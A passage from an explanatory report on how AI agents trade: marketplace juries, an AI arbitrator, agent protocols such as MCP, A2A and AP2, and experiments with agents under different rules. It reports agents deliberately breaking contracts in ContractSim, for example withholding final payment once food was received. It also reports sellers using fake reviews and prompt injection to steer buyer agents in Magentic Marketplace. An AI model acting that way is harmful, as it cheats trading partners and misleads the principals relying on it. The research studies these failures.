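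| Chance that each other juror notices | Average result of voting for the buyer | Average result of voting for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| **80%** | Gains $4.40 | Loses $4.60 |
| **30%** | Loses $2.35 | Gains $3.65 |

In the second row, the juror knows the truth and does better by voting against it. If all three jurors reason this way, they all vote for the wrong answer and get paid. Jurors who expect the others to skim the evidence also have no reason to spend time reading it.

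*Accord* (2026), which describes a similar system for the Solana blockchain, explicitly makes the required assumption that jurors believe the others are independently right more than half the time. The correct answer is then each honest juror's best response. *Accord* also compares every vote with the final ruling after any appeals, so a careful juror whom a careless majority outvotes can still win. This rewards jurors for predicting the last panel instead of the first, which helps only if the last panel is more careful. A jury of copies of one AI model would lack the independence that *Accord* assumes.

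Kleros has settled real cases about insurance, escrow payments and which tokens belong on a list. According to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023), it had resolved more than 1,500 cases since 2019, or roughly one a day, compared with nearly 1,000 a day for Taobao's juries in the period Kwan and colleagues studied. In 2020, *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* noted that nobody had measured how often Kleros's jurors were wrong, and described the claim that they converge on the truth as conjecture.

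### AI agents that bought from AI agents

All these procedures begin after a sale has gone wrong, but an agent can also fail its principal earlier, by choosing a poor offer when a better one was available. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market that Microsoft built and made public.

The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional and represented by AI agents. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one market and building contractors in another. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay.

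Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a plate of flautas in a restaurant with outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. If flautas cost $11 on average, an agent that bought them for $10 left its customer $12 better off if the restaurant had outdoor seating and $10 worse off if it didn't.

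When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading models still did better than an agent that picked the cheapest suitable menu without asking about features. But the models chose worse from longer lists. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

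Most agents contacted only a few businesses. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues calculate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. They warn that businesses might compete on speed rather than price or quality.

Taking the first offer isn't always a mistake. A related test of whether agents favour the first business in a list used three identical restaurants, and if their offers were identical too, the customer would have gained nothing by waiting for more. Gains fell as lists got longer, which is better evidence of harm, though Bansal and colleagues only suggest that early offers were part of the cause.

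Some businesses in the experiment were allowed to cheat in their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive used prompt injection to tell agents to avoid every competitor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business.

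Better models therefore solve part of the problem, and a marketplace could reduce the rest through its rules. It might hold offers for a minute and show them all at once, which would end the race to reply first. It might also remove listings that contain instructions to agents. It may also need a rule against exaggeration by sellers' agents. *Toolflation* (2026) ran 20 simulated markets in which AI agents competed to sell tools to other agents, and concluded that the sellers spontaneously distorted their markets by tailoring descriptions to AI buyers.

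No direct replication of the Microsoft experiment seems to have appeared, but later studies have found similar behavior in other settings. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels in New York. Five mostly weaker models chose whichever hotel came first 88% to 100% of the time, regardless of price or quality, so a booking site could steer them by reordering the list. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a trading session anchored later offers.

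Training can stop a seller's agent from fixing on the highest opening bid. In one example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained agent pursued the buyer who opened highest, at $10.50, and never learned that another of the three buyers was willing to pay up to $40.11. A trained agent tested all three, sold for $32.50 and captured 84.7% of the available gain, compared with 1.5% for the untrained agent.

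### An AI arbitrator without an award

The Microsoft market had no refunds, reviews or complaints, so a customer who got the wrong meal lost the money. If agents trade in large numbers, someone will have to hear their complaints cheaply, and AI is an obvious candidate.

The most prominent attempt so far, the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, is deliberately cautious. It opened on 3 November 2025 to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Both sides must agree to use it, according to Sinnott of the law firm Gowling WLG. The system reads their submissions, identifies the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, makes any changes and issues the award.

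The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association planned to extend it to other kinds of case later that year. The American Arbitration Association (2025) puts the savings at over 35% of the cost and 20% to 25% of the time, but these figures are estimates because there were no awards from which to measure them.

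Savings on that scale would matter in a construction case but hardly at all for the $20 lamp. Taking 35% off a $30 procedure leaves $19.50, so the buyer would need to be more than 97.5% sure of winning to justify the fee. Human review also sets a minimum cost, since ten minutes from a reviewer who earns $60 an hour costs $10, half the price of the lamp. For small claims, people could review only a sample of decisions or hear only the appeals. eBay did something similar with its strikes, but its automatic decisions could only help the buyer who appealed.

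An outside arbitrator has less reason than a marketplace to favour either side, because it doesn't sell listings or depend on a seller's fees. But it still needs business, and it may get few cases if sellers dislike it and can name the arbitrator in their standard terms, as the Legal Context Protocol allows.

### Disputes that never become precedents

When a court publishes a ruling, people outside the case learn how similar disputes will probably end. They lose this information when a dispute is resolved privately, though neither party notices the loss. Lawyers can advise on trades between programs partly because B2C2 sued Quoine in open court. If the two companies had used confidential arbitration, only they would have learned the outcome.

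The parties to a dispute have little reason to consider how a ruling would help others. Suppose 10,000 buyers have the same unsettled $20 question, and a clear ruling would save each of them $2. The ruling is worth $20,000 to the group, but a single buyer won't spend $5,000 on a lawsuit to get it. Almost none of these claims would reach a court even without marketplaces, so marketplaces don't create this problem. But they may hide it by quietly settling questions that people would otherwise complain about to legislators or judges. Contracts can also keep larger disputes out of court. Value Added Resource's *eBay User Agreement Update May 2025* (2025) quotes terms under which users generally waive the right to sue eBay before a judge or jury and accept arbitration instead.

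*Hyperlaw* (Thompson 2026) argues that AI could also send more disputes to court by making trials cheaper. Suppose a buyer claims $1,000 and thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, while the seller puts her chance at 50%. If a trial would cost each side $300, the buyer will accept anything above $400 and the seller will pay up to $800, so they can settle. If AI cuts each side's costs to $50, the buyer wants at least $650 and the seller will pay no more than $550. No amount satisfies both, so they go to trial, and the judge may set a precedent.

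Thompson calls this the litigation effect and contrasts it with a contracting effect, in which cheaper drafting leads to more complete contracts and so fewer disputes. In accident law, where the parties are usually strangers without a contract, he expects more cases and faster legal change. In contract law either effect could be larger, and people who dislike fast-changing law may use cheaper contracts to opt out of the courts. Courts with too many cases may also raise their fees, which would again shut out small claims.

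Marketplaces could supply some of the missing guidance by publishing anonymized decisions with reasons. They often don't explain their decisions even to the loser. PayPal, for example, says it generally rejects appeals that request an explanation. An AI system could draft reasons cheaply, but publishing them would make it harder for a marketplace to treat the next seller differently, so it would give up some of the discretion it now reserves.

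## Common technical standards for AI agents

eBay's rules apply only on eBay. An agent that buys from hundreds of shops, each with its own website, needs a way to ask any of them for a price and place an order. No company can make all those shops use one message format. But a common format is a coordination rule in its purest form, because agents that can't read a wholesaler's own format will buy their hinges elsewhere.

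### Forty-five translators or ten adapters

If ten firms' systems all use different formats, every pair of firms needs a program to translate between their formats, which makes 10 × 9/2 = 45 translators. With one common format, each firm needs only an adapter between its own system and that format, or ten adapters in all. One hundred systems would need 4,950 translators without a common format and 100 adapters with one.

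Newcomers benefit most from a common standard. If ten firms already use agents, an eleventh would need ten translators to reach them all without a standard, but only one adapter with it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes the same problem among early users of AI agents in finance and supply chains, who had to write new code for each pair of agents built on different software.

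### How the worse standard can win

The value of a format depends on how many others use it. Suppose an agent meets trading partners at random and can deal only with those that share its format. If a share *s* of partners use standard A and the rest use B, and a deal is worth *a* under A and *b* under B, the agent prefers A when

*sa* > (1 − *s*)*b*.

This is the same as saying that *s* must be greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*).

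Suppose two agents can make a deal only if they use the same standard, and a deal is worth 2 under standard A and 3 under standard B. A newcomer prefers A only if more than 60% of potential partners use it. A came out a year earlier, and 70 of the 100 existing agents already use it, while the other 30 use B. A newcomer therefore expects 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from A and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 from B, so it joins A. That makes A more attractive to the next newcomer, and B never catches up, so agents end up with deals worth 2 when they could all have had deals worth 3.

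No single agent can fix this, because one that moves to B alone loses most of its partners. But if 11 of the 70 agents using A moved together, B would become the better choice for everyone else. A company that runs 11 of those agents could make that move by itself, which is one reason large firms have so much influence over standards.

An agent can also support both standards, which lets it deal with everybody and gives it an expected payoff of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3. Adding B is worthwhile for a user of A if the second adapter costs less than 0.9. Once 17 of A's users have added B, a newcomer does slightly better with B alone than with A alone. A head start therefore matters much less when adapters are cheap. AI systems that write software should make them cheaper, though firms still have to test and secure each connection.

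### Which standard does which job

AI agents use different standards for different parts of a transaction. These are five of the main ones in late 2026.

| Job | Standard | Main developers | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reaching tools and data** | Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic | Agentic AI Foundation |
| **Finding and instructing other agents** | Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google | Agentic AI Foundation |
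| **Checkout** | Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI, Stripe and Meta | OpenAI and Stripe |
| **Proving permission to pay** | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | FIDO Alliance |
| **Paying for small digital services** | x402 | Coinbase | x402 Foundation |

The Agentic AI Foundation and the x402 Foundation are part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. The FIDO Alliance is an industry group that develops ways to log in without passwords.

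MCP is the clearest success. It gives AI systems one way to connect to databases, calendars and other software. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), developers were downloading its software kits more than 97 million times a month when Anthropic gave the protocol to the foundation in December 2025. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot already supported it, though they compete with Anthropic's Claude. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 2,500 contributors. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, cites Anthropic figures showing that monthly downloads have since passed 700 million.

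Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems may fetch the same kit many times a day. Tool calls are a better measure. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' agents called outside tools through MCP 98 times as often in August as in January. The January figure may have been very low, though, and a tool call need not involve a purchase.

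With A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and send it tasks. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025, and the first stable version, released in March 2026, added digitally signed cards. More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Support can mean little more than displaying a logo on a website, but Huawei uses the protocol to connect its phones' built-in assistant to agents inside other companies' apps.

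Checkout standards are less settled. ACP competes with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google and Shopify developed with several large retailers. In March 2026, according to Forkast, OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature it first built ACP for. However, Microsoft's Copilot Checkout also uses ACP. The same month, Gap's chief technology officer said that UCP gave merchants more control over the shopping experience, according to the research firm Forrester. Most agent orders may not involve either protocol, since only one in five in Forter's network went through any commerce protocol in late November.

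x402 takes its name from a status code that the web's designers reserved for "payment required". An agent asks a website for some data, and the site replies with this code and a price. The agent sends proof of payment, usually in a stablecoin, and gets the data. In April 2026 the crypto news site Unchained counted about 97 million x402 payments on Coinbase's blockchain so far, but only around 54,900 a day at that point. At that rate, 97 million payments would take nearly five years, and x402 was less than a year old, so use must have been much heavier earlier on. x402 also has a competitor, the Machine Payments Protocol. Stripe helped to create the competitor and belongs to the x402 Foundation as well, like the agent in the model that supports both standards.

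### One order through the protocols

The hinge order could use most of these standards. Suppose the furniture maker wants its agent to buy without asking again.

1. The agent connects to the firm's stock records through MCP and finds that it needs 4,000 hinges.
2. A manager approves the limits, such as 4,000 drawer hinges this month at no more than £2 each. The manager's device signs two AP2 records called open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Both name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
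3. The agent finds the wholesaler's agent through its A2A card, checks the signature and negotiates a price of £1.85.
4. Before ordering, it pays a data company 2p through x402 for a report on the wholesaler's credit.
5. The wholesaler's system draws up the order and signs it. ACP can handle this step, but AP2's designers made it to fit UCP, so this buyer would probably use UCP.
6. The agent signs two closed mandates, tied to that exact order by a hash. The company that holds the firm's payment details checks the payment mandate against the manager's limits and releases a limited credential, which the agent can use in place of a card number.
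7. The wholesaler checks the other mandate against its own copy of the order and the manager's limits. It then takes the £7,400, and both sides keep signed receipts.

The credential in step 6 is the least standardised part. Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and American Express have each built their own version, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and nobody has published an open standard that works across them.

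Most shoppers don't yet do step 2 either. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for agents to pay through merchants' existing systems, starting with some American subscribers on 13 November. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user still has to approve every purchase, for example with a fingerprint or face scan.

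Some rules in these protocols are not self-enforcing. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent that has shown a seller its open mandate must not use it again unless the seller rejects the order. Otherwise, an agent with permission for one order of 4,000 hinges could place that order with each of three wholesalers. An agent that broke this rule could still find plenty of sellers to deal with, and no single wholesaler would see the other orders, so someone who sees all the payments has to catch the violation.

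### What a signed mandate proves

A mandate records what the principal allowed, and the receipts record what the agent ordered. AP2 requires ordinary software, rather than a language model, to check the receipts against the mandate. This check settles some disputes much better than others.

| What went wrong | What the signed records show |
|---|---|
| **The agent paid £2.40 per hinge** | The order broke the £2 limit, so it wasn't authorised |
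| **The manager approved a final order for the wrong hinges** | The manager saw and accepted the mistake |
| **The agent chose flimsy hinges at £1.95** | The spending was authorised |
| **A thief took over the manager's account** | A valid signature, so investigators need other evidence |
| **The wholesaler shipped nothing** | An order and a payment, but no delivery |

The flimsy hinges are the hardest case because the firm has a bad purchase even though every signature is valid. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes a family that tells its agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Each payment was within the limit, and each company delivered what the agent ordered. A signature proves that the family authorised the spending, but not that the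 agent understood what they wanted or served their interests.

More detailed mandates would help. The family could forbid anything non-refundable unless they approve it first. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, but each one must come with a procedure for software to check it. Software can check a refund policy or the distance to a beach, but "somewhere the children will enjoy" still requires judgment. The furniture maker could specify the weight a hinge must bear. Buying flimsy hinges would then break the mandate if the seller's listing was accurate. If the listing was wrong, the firm would have an ordinary dispute over defective goods.

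The protocol also does not specify who pays when a transaction is disputed. An earlier version of AP2 listed evidence that might help in common disputes, but left each payment network to write its own liability contracts. The current version excludes dispute resolution from its scope.

Even good evidence depends on careful programming. The Agentic AI Foundation cites research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities in three platforms for agent commerce. Weak checks in the payment process allowed attacks whichever AI model the agent used.

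### What electronic orders left to contracts

Businesses faced a similar gap decades ago with electronic data interchange, in which one firm's computer sends orders and invoices directly to another's. Standard formats such as X12 and EDIFACT specified which part of a message was the quantity and whether it meant single items or boxes. They didn't determine whether an electronic order counted as a signed document, or who bore the loss if a message arrived damaged.

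Trading partners settled these points in separate contracts. The American Bar Association published a model agreement in 1990, and the European Commission recommended its own in 1994. Under the American model, a firm that received a garbled message had to tell the sender promptly, or the sender's record of the message prevailed. A wholesaler that received an order with an unreadable quantity and said nothing would therefore be bound by the furniture maker's record of 4,000 hinges.

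Such contracts suited firms that traded with each other for years. But, as with the translators, every pair needs its own, so ten firms that all trade with each other need 45 contracts. AI agents that deal with strangers need common terms as well as common formats. The Legal Context Protocol helps an agent find a seller's terms, but each seller can still write its own.

Card networks have banks and shops join a single set of rules, which lets a network use liability to spread a standard. Wagman writes that when the networks introduced cards with chips, they made whichever side hadn't adopted the chip bear some of the losses from counterfeit cards. In the adoption model, a newcomer gets a payoff of 1.4 from the worse standard and 0.9 from the better one. If using the worse standard also exposed it to expected losses of more than 0.5, it would choose the better one.

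### Rulings that follow an agent

Some researchers want protocols to carry much more of the law. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, propose a system with five layers:

- **Identity.** Each agent has a "soulbound" token, a digital credential that its owner can't transfer to anyone else.
- **Constraints.** Software checks an agent's planned actions against rules written in a form that machines can read.
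- **Dispute resolution.** Automated systems and Kleros-style juries handle most cases quickly, and people decide the difficult ones.
- **Market rules.** Disclosure, audits, competition policy and insurance give the companies behind agents a reason to behave well.
- **Portability.** An agent's identity, permissions and past rulings stay with it when it moves to another platform or country.

Common standards mainly add portability to the schemes for registering agents. Suppose a jury on one marketplace orders the wholesaler to pay £1,000 for bent hinges, and the wholesaler refuses. The ruling stays attached to the token of the wholesaler's agent. When the agent applies to join a second marketplace, that marketplace reads the token and rejects the agent until the wholesaler pays. The wholesaler could start again with a new agent, so Chaffer and colleagues want credentials to be traceable to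 an accountable person or organisation.

Marketplaces have a reason to adopt a common message format, since they lose trade if they reject it. They have less reason to honor each other's rulings, because a marketplace that ignores a ruling against a seller can admit that seller and collect its fees, which might be $5,000 a year. Publishing rulings in a common format won't change this incentive. Countries dealt with a similar problem through the New York Convention of 1958, under which more than 170 countries have agreed that their courts will enforce most arbitration awards made abroad. Marketplaces would need a comparable agreement, or customers who avoid any marketplace that admits known cheats.

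Insurers might provide some of the pressure to adopt common standards. In one scheme that Chaffer and colleagues discuss, an insurer puts up a deposit for an agent in return for a premium, and loses money if the agent misbehaves. The insurer would want to see past rulings before setting the premium. But several established insurers have been excluding AI from their policies. Chaffer and colleagues also warn that one flaw in a protocol could affect millions of agents at once, which is a danger with any widely used standard.

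The proposal leaves open who should run the registers and courts, since countries will want different answers. This is reasonable for a proposal meant to work across political systems, but it postpones the most contentious decision.

### Who gets a vote

Large companies write most of these standards. When the Agentic AI Foundation began, its top-tier members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (DBTA, *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*). The foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). People from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance's group on agent payments (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

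The x402 Foundation's charter ties influence to membership fees. Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement* lets each premier member, who pays $200,000 a year, appoint one board member. General members pay $25,000 to $75,000 and share a single seat, which the board fills. The foundation had 17 premier members and 18 general members when it began work in July (Linux Foundation, 2026). Non-profits and governments can join for free but have no vote on the board.

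The board controls the budget and any programme for certifying that products follow the standard, but the charter gives it no say over the technical work, which a separate project runs. x402 is free for anyone to use or alter, so if the big members made it worse for small sellers, the sellers could copy the code and change it back. However, their version would begin with no users, and in the adoption model a standard with no users has no value, however good it is.

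A developer keeps some advantage after giving its protocol to a neutral body. Nawrocki (2026) points out in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation helps keep Google deeply involved in the field. Google's engineers know the design well, and its products already use it.

Still, the checkout protocols suggest that even very large firms can't impose any standard they like. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users to offer merchants, yet it narrowed ACP to helping shoppers find products and gave merchants more freedom to run their own checkouts. People from Shopify and OpenAI, which back competing checkout protocols, now lead a joint working group at the Agentic AI Foundation.

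Lock-in may be more serious with the companies that supply the agents. Chaffer and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents with larger networks can often win better terms for their users, which attracts more users. Open formats help because they let the furniture maker change its agent without losing its suppliers. But it may still stay if switching would mean losing its order history or discounts. Chaffer and colleagues suggest that users organise to switch together, as the 11 agents did in the model.

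### When governments should step in

A government can end a stalemate between standards by requiring one of them. Suppose that half of all agents use A, half use B, and switching costs too much for anyone to move alone. With the values above, A's users get 1 each and B's users get 1.5. If the government required everyone to use A, the worse standard, they would all get 2, which would still be better than the split once the gains had covered the cost of switching. But if everyone already used A, a mandate would help only if the government chose B.

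Agent standards are still changing too fast for the law to require particular ones. AP2 has already replaced the mandates in its first version, and ACP has changed its main purpose. A law that required the 2025 versions would have locked in designs that their developers soon gave up. Chaffer and colleagues add that heavy regulation raises costs, which established companies can bear more easily than newcomers. They prefer to encourage competition, partly through rules that require dominant firms to let other companies' systems connect to theirs.

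Such a rule could leave the choice of format to the industry. Without one, a very large shop can ignore a common standard and still have customers, because agents need the shop more than it needs any one of them. But if the law made Amazon accept every agent that followed the standard, Amazon would lose much of its power to turn away agents it considers unsafe.

Governments have a better case for deciding who bears losses. Wagman argues that companies can easily agree on identity and payment formats because they all benefit, but that each would rather someone else were liable. Her card example partly contradicts this, since the card networks shifted liability without waiting for a law. They could because banks and shops had to accept their rules to handle their cards. No organisation has that kind of power over trade between AI agents, so a legislature may have to decide who pays for the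 flimsy hinges, even if engineers choose the format of the order.

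## Experiments with AI agents under different rules

Most arguments for giving AI agents contracts, courts and liability rules start from what these institutions have done for people. Researchers can also test the idea directly by putting AI agents in an artificial market, changing one rule and counting how often the agents cheat or fail to trade. In most recent experiments, language models told to pursue their own interests cheated when nothing stopped them. Findings on which institutions help vary much more.

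### A catering contract with no court

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, built a test called ContractSim. One AI agent plays a customer with $200 who wants pizza, pasta and soup every other week. The other plays a caterer who makes the dishes from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. They negotiate a contract in ordinary English and then carry it out over eleven weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks and the caterer cooks in even-numbered ones. Only the caterer knows what the ingredients cost, how much has spoiled and how much of each order went missing. The two can't renegotiate, and there is no court.

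Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated contracts, with each model told to maximise its own payoff. They agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations. When ingredient prices were stable, the contracts were fairly efficient. In the two most uncertain settings, mozzarella was equally likely to cost $1 or $3, and up to half of an order could go missing. Only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that on average left both sides better off than no deal in one of these settings, while seven did in the other. A simple program that opened with a high demand and gradually conceded did better than the models.

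None of the contracts covered what should happen if ingredients spoiled or a delivery fell short. This is surprising, given how easily agents can draft extra clauses. The models added such clauses when the prompt suggested it, but the clauses barely made the contracts easier to keep.

Sajja and colleagues ran 4,860 games with ready-made contracts to test separately whether the models would keep them. In many of these games, the model's partner was a program that kept the contract for as long as the model did. The models still broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

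GPT-5.6 Sol was at the top of that range when it played the customer. It typically received all the food and then withheld the final payment, when the caterer could no longer respond. It finished with money and food worth about $366 on average, compared with $344 for a program that kept its contracts. Claude Opus 5, playing the caterer, broke the contract in 42% of games. In one game, it deliberately stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients.

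The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, which suggests that difficulty wasn't the main cause. A preliminary analysis of their written reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate. The figure was 56% for caterers, who could also breach a contract because they ran out of ingredients. Since breaking a contract increased the models' payoff and they were told to maximise it, this is roughly the result expected in a prisoner's dilemma.

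Two additions to the prompt greatly reduced breaches. One was an instruction not to be the first to break the contract, and to plan ahead to avoid having to. The other was a warning that the game was repeated and that the model might lose later contracts with the same partner. Breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. Even a program designed to comply fell short in 2.8% of its games as a caterer, through bad luck. With both additions, customers' payoffs fell towards those of the compliant program, and caterers' payoffs fell well below the program's.

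The statement about later contracts was untrue. Each game used a fresh agent and ended after eleven weeks, so there was no future business to lose. The experiment therefore measured how models respond to a description of an institution that did not exist. In a real market, the other firm writes its own agent's prompt, and if breaches go unpunished, that firm earns more by leaving such warnings out.

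Some of the breaches look easy to prevent. An escrow program could have held the customer's final payment from the start, though it would still have needed confirmation that the food arrived.

### Why contracts did better than reputations

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, did build the institutions, inside the rules of very simple games. They tested six models in four games where each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if all cooperate:

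- The prisoner's dilemma.
- A three-player game in which each player decides whether to contribute to a shared pot.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, except that $2 moves from the player who named the higher price to the one who named the lower.

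The researchers scored each result from 0%, the payoff when everyone cheats, to 100%, the payoff when everyone cooperates. With no institution, the models averaged 7%.

| Institution | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | Players agree on payments between them that depend on what each one does | 80% |
| **Mediator** | Players may let a third party choose for them, under a published plan | 70% |
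| **Repetition** | The same players meet again and remember recent rounds | 59% |
| **Simple reputation** | Partners change, and each player sees the new partner's recent actions | 32% |
| **Detailed reputation** | Players also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on | 23% |

In theory, these institutions work about equally well. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the contract, the mediator, repetition and detailed reputation can each support full cooperation among rational players, if the game is likely enough to continue. But everyone cheating also remains an equilibrium, so a player has to expect the others to use the institution too. This turns the original dilemma partly into a coordination problem. The institutions differ in how much a player has to guess about what the others will do.

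A contract needs the least guessing. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, two cheats earn 1 each, and a cheat who exploits a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the victim with 0. Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who cheats pays the other player 2. One player's payoffs are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, no contract** | 2 | 0 |
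| **Cheat, no contract** | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate, with the contract** | 2 | 2 |
| **Cheat, with the contract** | 1 | 1 |

Once both have signed, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Neither has to trust the other, and the game's software moves the money.

A mediator can also make cooperation safe. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and cheat on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player then never earns less by delegating than by choosing its own move. If both delegate, each gets 2, and if only one does, the other can't exploit it. The two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate anyway. Tewolde and colleagues think this explains why contracts scored higher.

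Repeating the game gives players a strong incentive to cooperate, but it requires more of them, because the incentive depends on what each player expects the other to remember and forgive. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Two players who always cooperate can expect 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 each in total. A player who cheats from the start can expect only 7 if the partner cheats in every later round, with 3 coming from the first round and 4 from the rest.

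With reputation, a player also has to interpret what a new partner did to strangers. A partner who cheated last round may be dishonest, or may have been punishing a cheat. The detailed records were supposed to help players tell the difference, but the models did worse with them, and also did worse when the records went back further. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record at all. In such a market, agents have little reason to earn a good reputation.

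This doesn't refute Milgrom and colleagues' model of medieval trade, because traders in that model check a judge's list of unpaid judgments instead of reading raw histories, and CoopEval didn't include such a list. The poor results for longer and more detailed histories suggest that language models might do better with a short list of a third party's verdicts.

The ranking also depends on which models are playing. Tewolde and colleagues simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned most. Contracts, mediators and repetition all reached at least 99%, while the score without an institution fell to 2%. The gap between contracts and repetition therefore comes mostly from weaker models, which competition might drive out. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

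Some models gained more from contracts than others. One version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 114%, meaning it did better than it would have if all the agents had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56% and GPT-4o 45%.

### Contracts and laws that agents wrote themselves

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) used a board game called CT-Bench to test agents on deciding who owes what along a route, a much harder problem than choosing between two actions. Two agents cross a grid of red and blue squares, and each must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One begins with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's chips. An agent that reaches the far corner earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left.

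The agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves. Without contracts, they broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. Wyse and colleagues then let them negotiate one of several forms of contract before the first move. In the first, a program recorded which squares each agent would pay for and transferred the chips automatically. In the second, the contract was the agents' conversation, and an AI judge read it at every turn to decide whether it covered the move.

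On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 79% of games with contracts written in code, 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts written in words. The judge's rulings were highly accurate, and the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares. Neither kind covered quite enough squares, so the agents still needed to make more deals during the game. Agents with contracts in words proposed less than half as many of these deals as those with contracts in code, and often said the contract already covered them.

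The agents treated an incomplete contract as if it were complete. If a human buyer and seller find that their contract doesn't mention a closed port, they will usually call each other. Agents that don't notice the gap may not discuss it, and even a good judge can't help then, because their conversation contains nothing to enforce.

Some boards also gave the agents unequal bargaining positions, because one could finish alone while the other needed help. On these boards, contracts in code raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger agent's. This is some evidence that contracts don't mainly serve the strong, but it may reflect poor bargaining by the stronger agents. In a third kind of contract, the agents traded points instead of moves. On 39% of the unequal boards, the resulting deal gave points to only one of them.

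All six models were fairly old, each played only against itself, and most played each board once under each type of contract. The comparison between contracts written in code and contracts written in words needs repeating with newer models, which may be better at spotting what a contract leaves out.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studies groups of five agents that share a fishery and write rules for the whole group. The agents propose laws as short programs, see a preview of the effects and vote, and the software carries out whatever passes. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that survived without anyone starving was 52.5% without lawmaking and 75% with it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When there weren't enough fish for everyone, writing laws hardly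 helped.

The agents often drafted laws that would have saved the group by expelling a member, but then voted against them. In a controlled test, 8% of votes favoured such a law when the preview named the member to be expelled, compared with 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing the agents the law's full code didn't close the gap. Whoever designs the ballot may therefore greatly influence what agents agree to.

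### Sellers who know more than their buyers

In CoopEval, a player can see afterwards whether the other side cooperated, but buyers often can't tell whether a seller treated them honestly. A driver who pays a garage for a new gearbox may never learn that a cheap adjustment would have fixed the car. Erlei and Meub (2026) studied this problem in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using GPT-5.1 agents as four sellers and four buyers.

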